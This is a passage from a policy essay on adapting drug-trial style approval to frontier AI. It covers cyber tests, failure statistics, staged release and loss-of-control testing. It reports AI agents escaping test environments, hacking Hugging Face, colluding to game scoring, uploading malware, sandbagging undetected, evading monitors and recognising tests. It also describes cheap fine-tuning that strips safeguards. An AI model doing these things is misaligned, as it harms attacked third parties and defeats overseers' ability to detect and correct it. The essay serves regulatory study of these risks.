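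A more serious problem with the laboratory trial is its age. It ended in August 2025, and by the time the paper came out in February 2026, the models it tested were no longer the newest. Today's models are much more capable. Hong and colleagues warn readers not to treat their results as an estimate of the worst case. A developer might have to freeze a model for most of a year to learn from a trial like theirs, unless the regulator accepted results from an earlier model as evidence about a later one.

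### The UK cyber test

A model can attack a computer network by itself, so a hacking test needs no volunteers and can finish in days. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this network had stronger defences than an earlier one and no deliberately planted way in.

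GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut short the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per successful run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

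Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. The models had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The test therefore shows that they could take over the network from inside, but not that they could break in from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

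The error is less of a problem for the comparison between models, provided that all three had the same head start. Only the two Astra models could use it, though the institute concedes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

Other features of the test made the attack easier or harder than a real one. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security staff watching for intruders. It was also smaller than most company networks, with no cloud services or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer weak points to find.

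The test measures GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on one network quite precisely. Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply, with 95% confidence, that the model would succeed there at least 78% of the time. But the institute has a sample of one if it wants to draw conclusions about all company networks, just as doctors would if they gave a drug to the same patient 12 times.

The result of a trial can depend on the target. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that the model, tested on real software and hardware, solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category, Elite. Yet the model defeated the UK institute's hardest network on every attempt. If a law banned models that could defeat the hardest test available, GPT-6 Astra would have been allowed under Irregular's test and banned under the UK institute's.

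OpenAI says its Critical category covers novel attacks, as well as models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without help. The company set this threshold before it tested Astra, as a good trial requires, but it did not say how many systems count as "many", so the threshold alone doesn't settle whether Astra meets it. The UK institute says its results support the Critical rating.

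The institute also tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. This is the right way to test what a thief could do with stolen weights, but it is a poor test of what an ordinary customer can do. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that it had tightened the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra before launch. A regulator would need two trials, one of the model without safeguards and one of the product that people can buy.

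Doctors can use survival as an endpoint for decades, but hacking tests for AI models quickly become too easy. According to the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's earlier network in April, succeeding in 3 out of 10 attempts. The institute then spent five months building and securing a harder network, Zero Energy, and the Astra models solved it the first time they tried. A network that a model beats every time can't show whether the next model is more dangerous.

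### Best performance and consistent performance

A hacking test should measure the best a model can do, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. For a chatbot that talks to suicidal teenagers, the test should measure how often it fails, since it has to behave well every time.

Most AI benchmarks measure something closer to a model's best performance. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured the difference. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and the researchers asked 18 models each one several times.

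The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. If one success over several tries was enough, they scored 100%. But when a model had to be right every time, on every variant in a group, the average fell to about 86%. For the weakest of the 18 models, the gap between the generous score and the strict one was 80 percentage points.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the error rates are probably higher than in everyday use. They also did not test safety. Even so, the study shows why a regulator should ask for repeated runs and reworded questions. A developer could truthfully report that its model had passed a safety test once, even if the model failed one time in seven when testers repeated the test or changed a few words.

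### How many clean runs are enough?

Dangerous failures may be much rarer than one in seven. If a model fails at a rate *p* and runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance drops to 5% when *np* is about 3, so testers who see no failures in *n* runs can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

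| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as | Failures a day, at a billion uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |

If testers saw one failure, they would need about 4,700 runs, instead of 3,000, to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000.

Three million runs may be affordable for short conversations but not for long tasks. At $168 each, 3 million runs of the UK cyber test would cost about $500 million, more than three times the top of the cost range for a pivotal drug trial.

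The last column shows why even 3 million clean runs may not be enough. If a model gives a billion answers a day and fails once in a million, it will fail a thousand times a day. That would not matter much if the failures were bad restaurant recommendations, but it would if they were replies encouraging suicide. To be confident of less than one failure a day, testers would need 3 billion clean runs.

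The formula also assumes the runs are independent, and they often aren't. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so if one copy gets a question wrong, the others often will too. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 73% of the wrong answers came from questions that required looking at an image. Testers who left out those questions would have missed most of the errors, however many times they repeated the rest.

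Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering by calculating an effective sample size:

*effective runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)*

Here *m* is the number of runs per scenario, and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a scenario are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose testers run 30 scenarios 100 times each, for a total of 3,000 runs. If *ρ* is 0.5, those runs provide only as much information as about 59 independent runs. That would be enough to rule out a failure rate above 5%, but not one above 1 in 1,000.

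Correlated failures also matter after release. A drug that harms one patient in 10,000 usually harms a few patients at a time. A model with the same failure rate might fail at random, or it might fail every time someone mentions a particular drug, in which case thousands of people could get the same dangerous advice on the same day.

Attackers make the average failure rate even less useful, because they look for the inputs that work. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests when it tested attempts to bypass the cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. A skilled attacker would do better by learning from each refusal, and could then share the successful method with others. But repeated attempts may attract attention, and OpenAI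 applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

Testers can reduce the number of tests they need by concentrating on the situations where failure is most likely. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves a suicidal user, and dangerous replies happen only in those conversations. Then 3,000 tests with simulated suicidal users, none producing a dangerous reply, would lower the bound on the failure rate across all conversations to 1 in 10 million. This works only if the simulated users behave like real ones and testers have thought of all the dangerous situations.

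Aviation regulators rely on engineering analysis for very rare failures, but nobody understands a model's weights well enough to analyze them that way. An AI regulator would have to combine trials with monitoring after release, but monitoring comes too late for a failure that could cause a catastrophe the first time it happened.

### What would count as effective?

A trial can show that a drug is effective because the company names a use, such as treating high blood pressure, and the FDA approves the drug for that use. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, and people may use the same model to write tax software or to find comfort after a spouse's death.

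A regulator could approve models one use at a time. This would suit a companion chatbot whose maker claims it relieves loneliness, because a trial like the one by Fang and colleagues could test that claim. It would work poorly for a frontier model, because people would find thousands of untested uses and would have no doctor overseeing them, whereas a patient who takes a drug for an unapproved purpose has a doctor who prescribes it.

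It is also unclear whose benefit should count. A patient who takes a cancer drug gets both the benefit and the side effects, but a better AI model can help a programmer and harm a hospital whose records a hacker uses it to steal. Experts can't settle that trade-off by asking whether an informed user would accept the risk, because the hospital has not agreed to it.

Sometimes the same ability produces both the benefit and the harm. A company that hires a security firm to look for holes in its network would consider a product that broke in 12 times out of 12 very effective. Safeguards reduce both. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that frontier models were refusing requests from many people who defend networks.

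For frontier models, it would be more practical to require evidence of safety alone, as the 1938 drug law did, and set limits on particular harms. Customers can judge for themselves whether a model writes good code. But Tegmark wants companies to show that benefits outweigh harms, so his version would need at least a rough measure of benefit.

### Could staged release replace the three phases?

AI developers already release some models in stages, much as drug trials enrol more people in each phase. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes keeping models in sealed test environments during research, monitoring them closely while staff use them, and adding protections against misuse when the public gets access.

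OpenAI has also given different people different versions of its models. In August, days after delaying Astra, it offered vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI would soon release Astra broadly but let only a limited group of testers use its full power.

This resembles a sequence of trial phases but lacks several parts. Each phase of a drug trial has an endpoint, and a drug that does badly goes no further. OpenAI's programme for defenders is more like a prescription than a phase, because it controls who may use a powerful product and need not lead to general release.

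A regulator could turn staged release into a proper trial. Staff and paid testers would use the model first, as in Phase I, followed by a few thousand vetted outsiders. In the third stage, the developer would give the new model to a random sample of users and keep the rest on the old one for several months. Technology companies already compare versions of their products this way. With half a million users or more, they could detect harms far too rare for an ordinary trial to find.

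Users would have to agree to take part. Facebook drew heavy criticism in 2014 when researchers revealed they had altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 people without asking them, to see whether it affected their emotions. Researchers who wanted to study deaths or hospital visits would also need permission to link users' accounts to their medical records.

A regulator would learn much less about misuse from a staged release. The early users are people the developer trusts, so they are unlikely to include the criminals who would exploit the model later. A company could complete every stage without an incident because no serious attacker had access yet. Paid testers who imitate attackers can partly make up for this.

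Staging also protects people less if the developer publishes the weights. In 2019, OpenAI published the weights of four versions of GPT-2, from smallest to largest, over nine months while it looked for signs of misuse. If it had found any, it could have held back the larger versions, but it could not have recalled those people had already downloaded.

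## Can a test show that people will keep control?

Tegmark and Amodei both want developers to test whether people could lose control of a frontier model. This is harder to test than hacking ability. Developers can test hacking by checking whether a model takes over a simulated network, but control also depends on the people supervising the model.

### What control means

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for American states, contains a usable definition of control. Under the bill, a court deciding whether a model was defective would consider whether a person had a genuine capacity to "understand, direct, and countermand" it, and so could have prevented the harm. Countermanding a model means overruling it, for instance by cancelling an action or switching the model off.

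The people running the model need enough information to notice a danger and the technical means to step in before the damage becomes permanent. Somebody also needs real authority to overrule the model. A model could still be found defective if nobody could use its stop button in realistic conditions. The right controls depend on how independently the model works. A person can approve each action of a coding assistant, but an agent, a model that works through a long task by itself, may need preset limits, constant monitoring and a way to halt it.

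OpenAI's experience in summer 2026 shows that a company can have some of these things and lack others. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, a security tool alerted staff on 27 June to odd network activity by agents in a hacking evaluation, and the staff on call decided that they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July the company took a compromised internal system offline, and two days later it resumed the evaluations. Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI could have stopped the evaluation in June, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that the company did not know about the attack while it was happening.

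Testing the model alone would not have revealed this weakness, because part of it lay in how staff interpreted an alert. The same model could be under control at one company but not at another, so a regulator would have to approve a model together with the arrangements for supervising it. A developer that releases open weights can't provide such arrangements, because it can't supervise the people who download the model.

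### Ability, tendency and safeguards

People lose control of a model only if it can escape their control, it tries to, and the safeguards fail. In February and March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which copies of a model run without the company's permission. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. According to the summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR found that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but not one that could withstand a serious effort to shut it down.

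| What testers do | What a pass would show | What a pass would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: tell the model to break out of a sealed test environment | It can't break out of that environment, provided that it really tried | Whether it could with more time, better tools or other agents' help |
| Tendency: give the model a reason to overstep its instructions | It behaves well in situations like the ones tested | What it does in situations nobody thought of, or when it doesn't suspect a test |
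| Safeguards: have a model attempt something forbidden | Monitors catch attempts of that kind | Whether they would catch a more skilful attempt, and whether staff would act on the alert |

The simplest reassurance used to be that AI systems weren't capable of escaping human control. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to write, judged that they lacked the capabilities for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, according to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That was before the summer's break-ins and before the two Astra models succeeded on the UK institute's hardest network. By September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. Developers increasingly have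 to argue that their models won't try to escape, or that somebody would catch them if they did.

The three parts combine in a simple formula:

chance of losing control = chance the model can escape × chance it tries, if it can × chance the safeguards fail, if it tries.

Multiplying invented figures of 50%, 2% and 5% gives 1 in 2,000. The formula is sound, but tests don't measure quite what it requires. They show whether monitors catch the attempts that testers know how to arrange, while the last term concerns the attempts that a model capable of escaping would choose to make. If monitors missed half of those, the result would rise to 1 in 200. A more capable model might also raise all three terms together, much as one burst engine disabled all three hydraulic systems on the DC-10.

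### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model might exploit this by acting more safely and cooperatively than it otherwise would, or by deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities.

Experts and developers both report that models are increasingly aware of being tested. The *International AI Safety Report*, quoted in Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*, found that reliable testing before release "has become harder to conduct", partly because models more often tell tests from real use. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models had. Anthropic's safety report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, *Claude Fable 5*, acknowledges that these models do not always say when they are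 aware of being tested, so counting such remarks understates the problem.

Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra rarely misbehaved but often recognised that it was being tested. According to Transformer, Apollo said the low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

Suppose, using invented numbers, that experts think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a safe model always passes the test. If a dangerous model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass cuts the chance of danger to about 1%. If a dangerous model would pass 90% of the time because it usually recognises the test, a pass cuts the chance only to about 9%. Thousands of runs without a failure can rule out a common failure, but they add little evidence of safety if the model behaves well because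 it recognises each run as a test.

Car regulators faced this problem with Volkswagen, which admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers had found the difference in emissions by measuring exhaust on the road. AI testers can similarly build tests from records of real use, although a model may still detect that a database is fake or that nobody answers its emails. Investigators could also look for the deceptive code that Volkswagen's engineers wrote, but AI testers have no equivalent code to look for because engineers don't write evaluation awareness into a model.

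The best reply is to look inside the model. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that testers looking for deception can no longer rely on a model's visible behaviour. With access to the model's internal calculations, they can look for signs that it recognises a test, and even suppress them. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found that the model misbehaved more in some tests. The method can therefore reveal misbehaviour that an ordinary test misses, but nobody can yet be sure that it removes all of a model's awareness of being tested.

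Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic ran simulations in September to see whether its models would repeat the summer's break-ins. Whenever Claude Opus 5 or Claude Mythos 5.1 did something seriously harmful, it had first correctly stated that its surroundings were simulated. A model that attacks a fake company because it has identified the company as fake may be harmless in real life. But Mythos 5 had made the same statement during one of the summer's break-ins, while it was on the real internet.

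Anthropic at first accepted the model's explanation and told the public in July that its models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. The September assessment withdrew that claim. Researchers had replayed parts of the incident with stronger hints that the targets were real, and Mythos 5 mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. So the justification a tester reads in a model's reasoning may not be the reason it acted.

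### Models that hide what they can do

Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call "sandbagging", undermines only reassuring test results. A model that fails to take over a test network may not have tried, whereas success shows that it has the ability.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra describes adversarial tests in which researchers pushed the model to evade the company's monitors. Astra was able to underperform without the monitors detecting it. It was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works. OpenAI wrote in the full safety report that if Astra tried to sandbag (deliberately underperform) covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

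Researchers pushed the model to hide, so these results measure its ability to do so rather than its tendency. They don't show that Astra underperformed in its real safety tests. Whether it did hardly matters in cybersecurity, because Astra did so well in the UK institute's test. It matters wherever a low score is the reason for allowing a release, as it might be in biology.

In 2025, METR used two checks to judge whether GPT-5's test results were misleading. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming. OpenAI's answers to METR's "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident in the results. However, the checklist relies on the developer's honesty, and the review works only if a model's reasoning reveals what it is doing, which Astra's does less than its predecessor's.

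Testers can also check for hidden abilities by training the model further. In experiments published in 2024, researchers taught models to hide an ability, and a small amount of further training often brought it back. A regulator could require such training before accepting a low score. The tester would need good examples of the dangerous task and permission to retrain the model, which developers seldom give outsiders.

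### Situations that nobody tested

A model can also pass a test honestly and then meet a situation its testers never thought of. Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and 15 systems installed it.

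Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. Its safety report had rated Mythos 5's conduct as roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. But the company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. When researchers built one afterwards, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8.

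They built two other simulations. One gave models coding tasks they could not finish without probing or breaking out of a simulated test environment. The other was a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face.

| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempts to leave the test environment | Attacks on the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
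| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Mythos 5 did worst in the hacking exercise, but Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the test environment more often. A regulator who used only the Hugging Face simulation would have passed all five models. The percentages don't measure how often the models would behave badly in real use, because Anthropic used an AI auditor that tried to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often such situations arise outside the test.

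The audits also failed to settle which of two versions of Mythos 5 Anthropic should release. One version had been trained with extra exercises in accepting limits, such as impossible tasks where the right answer was to give up. The version without those exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than the company had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

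OpenAI's results depend on the situation too. After the Hugging Face attack, the company built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute used different scenarios and found that Astra took malicious actions up to 12% of the time when it was unclear whether the model had permission to use the internet. The essay *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* cites this result and suggests that OpenAI's training may fix each known problem without removing the cause. The two results can't settle whether this is true, because the tests differed in other ways. But OpenAI's 0% doesn't mean that Astra always stays within its permissions.

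The result of a single run can depend on chance. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When Anthropic replayed the same moment many times, the model stopped in only about 5% of the replays.

Developers usually respond to a new failure by adding it to their tests. Anthropic has done this with its three simulations, and expects that other gaps remain. Monitoring during real use can catch some of what tests miss, but monitors need testing too. Anthropic ran its monitors on the records of the incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but another new system, which reviews records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The live monitors' success is encouraging, but Anthropic designed them to detect attempts to leave a test environment, so it is weaker evidence that they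 would catch unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

### What one agent would not do alone

Anthropic's models each acted alone, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face acted as a group, which testing one agent at a time would have missed.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises and meant to keep them apart. Many of the agents that began to cheat had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the exercise was scored so they could trick the scoring system.

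The group did things no single agent could have done. Some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to gather information for the rest. One agent gave others hundreds of assignments. Agents also joined the attack despite recognising that it fell outside their tasks.

Testers can respond by testing groups of agents, and Anthropic says it is adapting its evaluations to do so. This is expensive, and each group provides little statistical evidence. The 700 attackers read the same messages and influenced one another, so the episode is closer to one observation than to 700. To estimate how often groups go wrong, testers would have to run many separate groups, each large enough for such cooperation to develop.

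Somebody would also have to read the results. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to study roughly a week of activity, and they relied heavily on AI systems that they describe as often unreliable. Commenters on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the investigators mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to that model. The investigators saw no sign that the model lied to them, but one of its analyses failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively.

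The investigation was also limited because OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information, and because the agreed scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The public therefore has good independent evidence of what the agents did, but has to rely on OpenAI's own account of why nobody stopped them.

### When the trial does the damage

The developer was running a safety test in all these incidents. Drug trials can also hurt people. In 2006 six healthy men at a London hospital received the first human doses of an experimental antibody, minutes apart. All six suffered multiple organ failure but survived. European regulators then advised companies to wait longer between dosing the first volunteers, so that if one reacted badly, they could stop before dosing the others.

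Making AI tests more accurate can make them less safe. OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. The Future of Life Institute's bill favours testing controls in realistic conditions, not only in a sealed environment, because sealed tests can give misleading results. But realistic conditions also add danger. When the UK institute gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet for a test, the model took unauthorised actions there, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

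An AI regulator could review plans for the riskiest tests in advance, as the FDA does for human trials. It could require the developer to show that the test environment is sealed, that someone is watching it and that one person can stop every agent at once. It could also limit the number of agents at first, much as a drug company treats one volunteer before the next. An approval law that applied only once test results were finished would have come too late to help Hugging Face.

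### Harms without probabilities

These obstacles make it hard to estimate the chance of losing control. Carpenter and Ezell raise the deeper objection that there may be no meaningful number to estimate.

The economist Frank Knight described a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. With AI, people may not even be able to complete the list. Drug regulators rarely face either problem so severely. For example, a branch of cardiology studies the effects of cancer drugs on the heart, but nobody has comparable records of AI systems escaping human control.

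Testers also tend to look for dangers that people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming with the stress tests that banks underwent before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5 had a similar gap. The company already knew that its models could behave recklessly, but the audits did not include the particular situation that brought this behaviour out.

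Carpenter and Ezell warn that being able to imagine the end of the world doesn't justify the strictest possible rule, and they say a regulator should also consider how people would respond to a developing disaster. Their argument is a useful check on Tegmark's position, although a loss of control might be the one disaster in which people could no longer respond.

A regulator can avoid part of the problem by testing things that don't require estimating a probability, for example with an unannounced drill. Testers would have a model start a harmless imitation of a break-in and measure how long the company took to notice it and shut down every agent involved. That time would be the endpoint, and the pass mark could depend on how much damage an agent might do in that time. In July OpenAI took about eight days to notice that something was wrong. A drill would test the understanding and the power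 to countermand that the Future of Life Institute's definition requires, though passing it would not prove that staff would notice a subtler attempt.

Tegmark wants companies to calculate a probability anyway. He said it was not enough for them to feel good about a system, and that his own calculations gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat (The Guardian, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, 2025). *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), a paper from his group at MIT, calls the probability that a powerful AI escapes control the "Compton constant", after a story that the physicist Arthur Compton worked out the odds of the first atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere. The researchers had weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones in four simplified games. When the gap in general ability was large,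 they estimated that supervision would succeed between 9% and 52% of the time, depending on the game. The 52% came from a game in which a supervisor who guessed would have been right half the time.

There are good reasons to doubt that such figures predict a real loss of control. The stronger models were role-playing an escape because researchers had given them that part, which is very different from escaping. Expert estimates range from negligible, in the view of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 10–20% for Amodei and 90% for Tegmark. Tegmark's estimate also concerns a future superintelligence, so a regulator couldn't use it to decide what to do about next year's model. Engels and colleagues call their work a first small step, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists how to assess loss-of-control risk as a subject for research.

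Tegmark's demand still has some value, because a company that must defend a number has to reveal its assumptions. Engels and colleagues also point out that the risk recurs with each new generation of models. If each generation carried a 5% chance that people would permanently lose control, the chance that they were still in control would fall below half after 14 generations.

### Safety cases

If no single test can show that people will keep control of an AI system, a regulator could ask the developer for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Britain began requiring one for every offshore oil platform after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. Nuclear and railway companies also write them.

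A safety case for a frontier model might begin with the claim that the model will not cause a catastrophe by escaping control if customers use it through the developer's own servers during the next six months. The developer would support this with narrower claims, such as that the model can't copy itself to outside computers, that it rarely oversteps its instructions, and that monitors would catch it if it did. For each claim, the developer would give the evidence, the assumptions behind it and the reasons it might be wrong.

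A developer might cite 10,000 clean runs to support a claim that its model rarely oversteps its instructions. A reviewer would ask how often the model recognised that it was being tested, whether any of the tasks were impossible, and whether agents could communicate with one another. If the answers were poor, the developer could run better tests or rely more on its monitors, which the reviewer would then examine more closely. A pass mark doesn't allow for this exchange, but it lets a developer know in advance what it must achieve. Anthropic didn't know this when the Commerce Department restricted its models in June.

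Safety cases can fail badly when nobody seriously tries to refute them. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official inquiry later found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An AI developer that wants to launch next month has an even stronger incentive to believe its own safety case.

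After the summer's incidents, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in its risk reports. The change was candid, but the two terms have no agreed numerical meaning, and the company released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with the higher rating. Under an approval law, the regulator would have to say in advance which rating was too high for release and what evidence would move a model from one rating to the next.

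A safety case should also state what would make it invalid. For instance, if the safety case for GPT-5.6 Sol relied on monitors reading the model's chain of thought, OpenAI could not reuse it unchanged for GPT-6 Astra, whose chain of thought reveals less.

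## What needs approval, and when

The molecule the FDA approves stays the same for as long as the company sells it, but an AI developer can retrain its model after approval, connect it to new tools or let customers alter it. An approval law therefore has to define which changes create a new product. A developer could win approval for one model and sell another if the definition is too narrow, and would need permission to fix a bug if it is too broad.

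A regulator could approve the model, meaning one particular set of weights. It could instead approve the system, which also includes the instructions, tools, safeguards and monitoring around the weights. Or it could approve the developer and inspect its procedures for testing and changing models.

| Case | Rule based on the model | Rule based on the system | Rule based on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
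| Small update to an approved model | New approval, because the weights have changed | New approval if the change affects safety | None, if the developer follows its approved procedure |
| Customer's fine-tuned version | New approval | New approval if the change affects safety | The developer must control what customers can change |
| New tools, or a team of agents | None | New approval | The developer must test the tools and teams it offers |
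| Open-weight model altered after download | New approval, from whoever altered it | The same | The developer must test likely alterations before publishing |
| Model used only inside the company | None, if the law covers only release | Approval of the model's tools and access | Approval of the company's internal safeguards |

### Updates and customers' versions

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users found that it flattered them excessively. The company withdrew the update within days. If every change to a model needed approval, the update would have been reviewed before release, but every urgent security fix would also have been delayed. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed blueprint for approving frontier models, proposes a lighter process for urgent safety fixes. A developer that retrains an approved model to remove a newly discovered danger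 would notify the regulator and could usually keep selling the model while testers repeated a sample of the original tests.

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a new disclosure after a "substantial modification". It defines this as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, if the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The definition is nearly circular, because a developer may not know whether a change needs an assessment until it has done one. Read literally, it might also exclude an update like OpenAI's, which changed the model but not how people used it. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write clearer criteria.

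Since 2022, Congress has allowed medical device companies to submit a plan for future software changes with their application, and make those changes later without applying again. An AI regulator could approve routine fixes in the same way. It should compare each version with the last one it fully reviewed, so that small changes don't add up to a large one unnoticed.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, as a tutoring company might do with its own lessons. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have treated a fine-tuned version as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to the California State Assembly. Under EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation.

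Neither threshold would catch fine-tuning, the cheapest way to make a model dangerous. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A regulator could instead review a developer's fine-tuning service before it opens to customers, and check whether the developer screens customers' training examples. The July bill lists a new fine-tuning service as an example of a substantial modification. Customers who retrain a model heavily could be treated as aviation regulators already treat a firm that makes a major change to another company's aircraft. The firm needs a supplemental certificate, which covers the change and its effects on the original design.

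### New tools, teams and downloads

A model can become much more capable without a change to its weights. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* gives the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's model a far better programmer by connecting it to outside tools and databases. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes researchers who combined six freely available models and outperformed GPT-4o on a standard test, although each was too small for American frontier laws to cover.

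If approval applied to the model, one OpenAI agent would count as the same product as the 1,200 that found a way to communicate last summer. A rule based on the system would distinguish them, but taken literally it would require a new approval whenever a customer connected a model to their email. The regulator could avoid this by approving a range of uses. *Certified Safe* proposes a "model deployment card" that lists the conditions under which a company may deploy the model and makes any other deployment illegal. A card might allow up to 20 agents at once and forbid unsupervised internet access, and customers could build anything within those limits.

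These limits are useless once a developer has published the weights, because anyone who downloads the model can ignore them. A law could require approval for altered versions, but criminals would ignore the requirement. The regulator can therefore act effectively only before publication. *Certified Safe* would have testers use every method of drawing out a model's abilities that its future users will have, which for open weights includes retraining. Testers should give no credit to a safeguard that a downloader could remove for 20 cents.

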